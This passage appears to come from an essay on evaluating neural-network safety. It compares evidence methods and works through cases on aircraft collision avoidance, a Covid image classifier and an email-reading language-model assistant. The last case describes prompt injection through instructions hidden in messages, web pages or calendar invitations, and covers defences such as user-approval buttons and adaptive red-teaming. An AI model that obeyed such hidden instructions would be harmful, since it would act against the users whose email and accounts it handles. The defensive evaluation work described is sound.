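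The two measured rates are identical in both cases. The developer could attack the combined system directly, but confirming a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would cover only the kind of attack tested. With an explanation, the developer needs far fewer attempts. Once someone has found that the rare language causes the model's failures, a few dozen requests in that language will show whether the filter fails too.

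A proof would support a different step in the safety case. The developer could verify a small filter, as in the safeNLP benchmark, but would then need separate evidence that real attacks fall inside the region the proof covers.

Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer see which claims have no evidence. A safety case can still be persuasive and wrong, especially since the developer who writes it usually wants to release the system. It is more credible if the developer states beforehand what would overturn it, which is close to what Durán wants for reliability. For example, outsiders can check a commitment to withdraw the system if anyone defeats both the model and the filter with the same method.

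### The methods side by side

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. It lists the sizes of networks on which researchers have made each method work, so these sizes will change.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Size of network | What it supports | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Outputs, or weights for gradient attacks | Low for standard attacks, expert time for adaptive ones | Any | A failure exists; robust accuracy is no higher than measured | A weak attack makes a network look strong |
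| Exact verification | Weights | Seconds to hours per property, and some never finish | 138 million weights on easy properties; some transformers under 80,000 are too hard | No allowed change breaks the stated property | The property may leave out the real threat |
| Lipschitz-bounded design | Control of training | One run per input | 2 billion weights | No change within a small distance alters the label | Readers take a small distance for general safety |
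| Randomized smoothing | Outputs | Thousands of runs per input | Any that can run that often | The same, at a stated confidence | The guarantee covers the noisy vote, not the original network |
| Search for causes | Usually weights | Computation and people's judgement | Large image classifiers | Predictions of new failures, once tested | A plausible cause may be false, and a poor tool finds nothing |
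| Verified explanation | Weights | Seconds to hours per input | 17 million weights | Certain features are enough for one prediction | Readers generalise from one input |
| Estimate from the network's structure | Weights, perhaps a record of training | Varies | Transformers with four layers | Rates of failures too rare to sample | Structure that nobody noticed can make the estimate too low |
| Record in use | Outputs and correct answers | Months of use | Any | The failure rate under the same conditions | Conditions change and attackers adapt |

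Evaluators' access to a model often determines which methods they use. An outsider who can only send inputs and read outputs has to rely on attacks, smoothing and a record of use.

Guaranteeing one property can weaken another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes how privacy researchers, who also couldn't rely on failed attacks as evidence, turned to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained network. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training. Networks trained this way tend to be less robust to adversarial examples, so a developer who adds the privacy guarantee should test robustness again.

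### An aircraft collision-avoidance network

Katz and colleagues tested prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs either advice to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or a result of no conflict.

Proof should come first here. The inputs are few and each has a clear meaning, so engineers can write down a requirement such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, never report that there is no conflict". Testing can't quite establish that the requirement always holds. A computer that checks a million points per second could test 100 values for each input, or 10 billion points in all, in under three hours, but an error could lie between the points. A verifier also covers the gaps, and the best verifiers can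 now prove or disprove every property in the standard benchmark.

Some of those properties turn out to be false. An engineer who receives a counterexample has to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong. An explanation is unusually easy to get here, because the engineer can hold three inputs fixed, plot the network's advice over the other two, and see how large the faulty region is and where it lies.

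The proofs don't show that the requirements are the right ones. Each requirement covers a single piece of advice, but two aircraft may come too close because of a series of decisions that each looked acceptable. A proof about the network also assumes that the inputs are true. If a sensor fails, or someone broadcasts a false position, the network may give the correct advice for an aircraft that isn't there. The evaluator should therefore also simulate whole encounters, with faulty sensors and pilots who react late. Given the Ariane 5 failure, they should also check that the speeds in the proof cover the aircraft that will carry the system, and repeat the proof if they don't.

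### A medical image classifier

Evaluators of the Covid detector should first look at its accuracy on patients from hospitals that supplied no training images, reported separately for each hospital and patient group. This would probably have exposed the shortcut, because the difference between the two original collections would have been absent from the new images.

A model that gets a good result may still have relied on a shortcut that all the hospitals share. The next step is to look for one with a saliency map or a similar tool, and to treat whatever it finds as a guess that needs testing. Vandenburgh describes an example from 2021, in which DeGrave and colleagues used explanations of Covid detectors to create images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients. The detectors did worse on these images.

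The test matters because a suspicious explanation can also be a false alarm. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, z is 1.3, and an explanation would reasonably say that y contributed. But if y had been 0, z would have been 1 and the answer the same. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. The program uses an irrelevant feature and is never wrong.

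A certificate against small changes covers tiny alterations that only someone with access to the file could make. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, many pixels change a great deal and the certificate no longer applies, although nothing relevant to the diagnosis has changed. A hospital that can secure its files has little reason to seek this protection, especially since adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and, according to Cresswell, widens the differences in accuracy between classes.

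If the images come from people who gain from a particular diagnosis, such as a clinic that an insurer pays for each treatment, the evaluator should instead commission adaptive attacks. These should cover any change to the images that such a clinic could make.

Doctors can have good reason to believe a diagnosis and still disagree about treatment. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable program that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They emphasize the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Evaluators can help by reporting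 missed cases and false alarms separately, since the two doctors would weigh them differently. After the program is released, the hospital should keep comparing diagnoses with outcomes, and test the program again when its scanners or patients change.

### A language-model assistant

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that reads a user's email, searches the web and sends replies. Anyone can give it instructions, directly or by hiding them in a message or web page it will read. Attacks are certain, and the model is far too large for a verifier to check.

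Evaluators should first look at the results of attacks on the complete product by people who know its defences and have time to adapt. Developers commonly publish safety test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. As in the comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, a success rate in a system card means little without the number of attempts allowed. Readers also need to know whether the filters were on, who or what judged the answers, and whether the attackers could change their methods after each refusal.

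The most useful thing to add to an attack success rate is an explanation of why the attacks succeeded. If a system card reports only that 3% of attacks succeeded, a customer can't tell whether the failures have anything in common. If it also reports that nearly all of them came from instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the customer can turn off the calendar feature, and the developer can write new attacks of the same kind to test whether a repair works on more than the original examples. KataGo's history suggests that the first repair often fails against new attacks.

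Neither the rate nor the account of causes guarantees that the next attack will fail. The best guarantees for such a product concern the ordinary software around the model. If the program that sends email requires the user to press a button, a hidden instruction cannot make the assistant send one on its own, whatever happens inside the network. Engineers can verify such a rule with established methods. The user might still approve a harmful message without reading it carefully, so the evaluator should also test that with real users and realistic messages.

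There is no such button for forbidden advice, because the text itself is harmful. The company can only make attacks harder and notice them sooner. It should limit repeated attempts, keep records that let investigators reconstruct a successful attack, and decide before release which findings would make it withdraw the assistant.
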